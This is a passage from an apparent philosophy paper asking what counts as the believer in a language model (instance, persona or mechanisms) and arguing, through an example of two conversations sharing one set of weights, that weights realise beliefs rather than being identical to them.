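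They give three options for who the believer is, and don't choose between them. The first is the virtual instance. The second is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so the change from the assistant to Aura brings in a new mind. The third is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona, so Aura is the same mind in every conversation where it appears. They include the two persona options because a persona has more consistent beliefs and values than a conversation or a model does.

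The problem with the second option is that Aura can still draw on everything in the cache from before the change. The railway worker Phineas Gage kept his memories after an iron rod went through his head and his character changed, and most people would say he was still the same man. The problem with the third option is that two users can tell Aura contradictory things, so that one mind believes both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with a person who believes different things at different times. But a person who changes her mind gives up the earlier belief, while the two conversations may go on side by side and never affect each other.

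### One set of weights, many believers

Suppose Anna and Ben are having separate conversations with the same model, and each conversation is a believer. Both conversations treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris because of the same state of the weights, W. If each conversation's belief is identical to W, the two beliefs are identical to each other. Now Anna convinces her conversation that the tower has moved to Lyon. Its belief that the tower is in Paris ends, while the belief in Ben's conversation continues. One belief can't both end and continue, so at least one of the two was never identical to W. Anna's case alone is enough to show this, because her conversation's belief ended while W stayed the same.

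An identity theorist could say that the believer is the model. Then there is only one belief, W, and Anna has only got the model to go along with a story. This is more plausible for the tower than for the model's character, since the general facts that Lampinen and colleagues tested stayed roughly stable while the answers about consciousness reversed. But "the weights" can mean a list of numbers or the physical state of one machine's memory. The list has no location, and if the service runs on a thousand machines, there are a thousand physical states that the one belief could be identical to.

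Alternatively, the theorist could identify each conversation's belief with W together with that conversation's cache. The two beliefs are then different states that share W, and Anna can end one of them by adding to her conversation's cache. But most of the cache has nothing to do with the tower. The belief would also move whenever the service moved the conversation to another server, and if the service rebuilt the cache there, the theorist would have to decide whether it was still the same belief.

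The realisation view explains the example more easily. W can be part of what realises a belief in Ben's conversation and in thousands of others without being identical to any of those beliefs. W is still there in Anna's conversation, but because of what she has added to the cache, it no longer realises the belief that the tower is in Paris.
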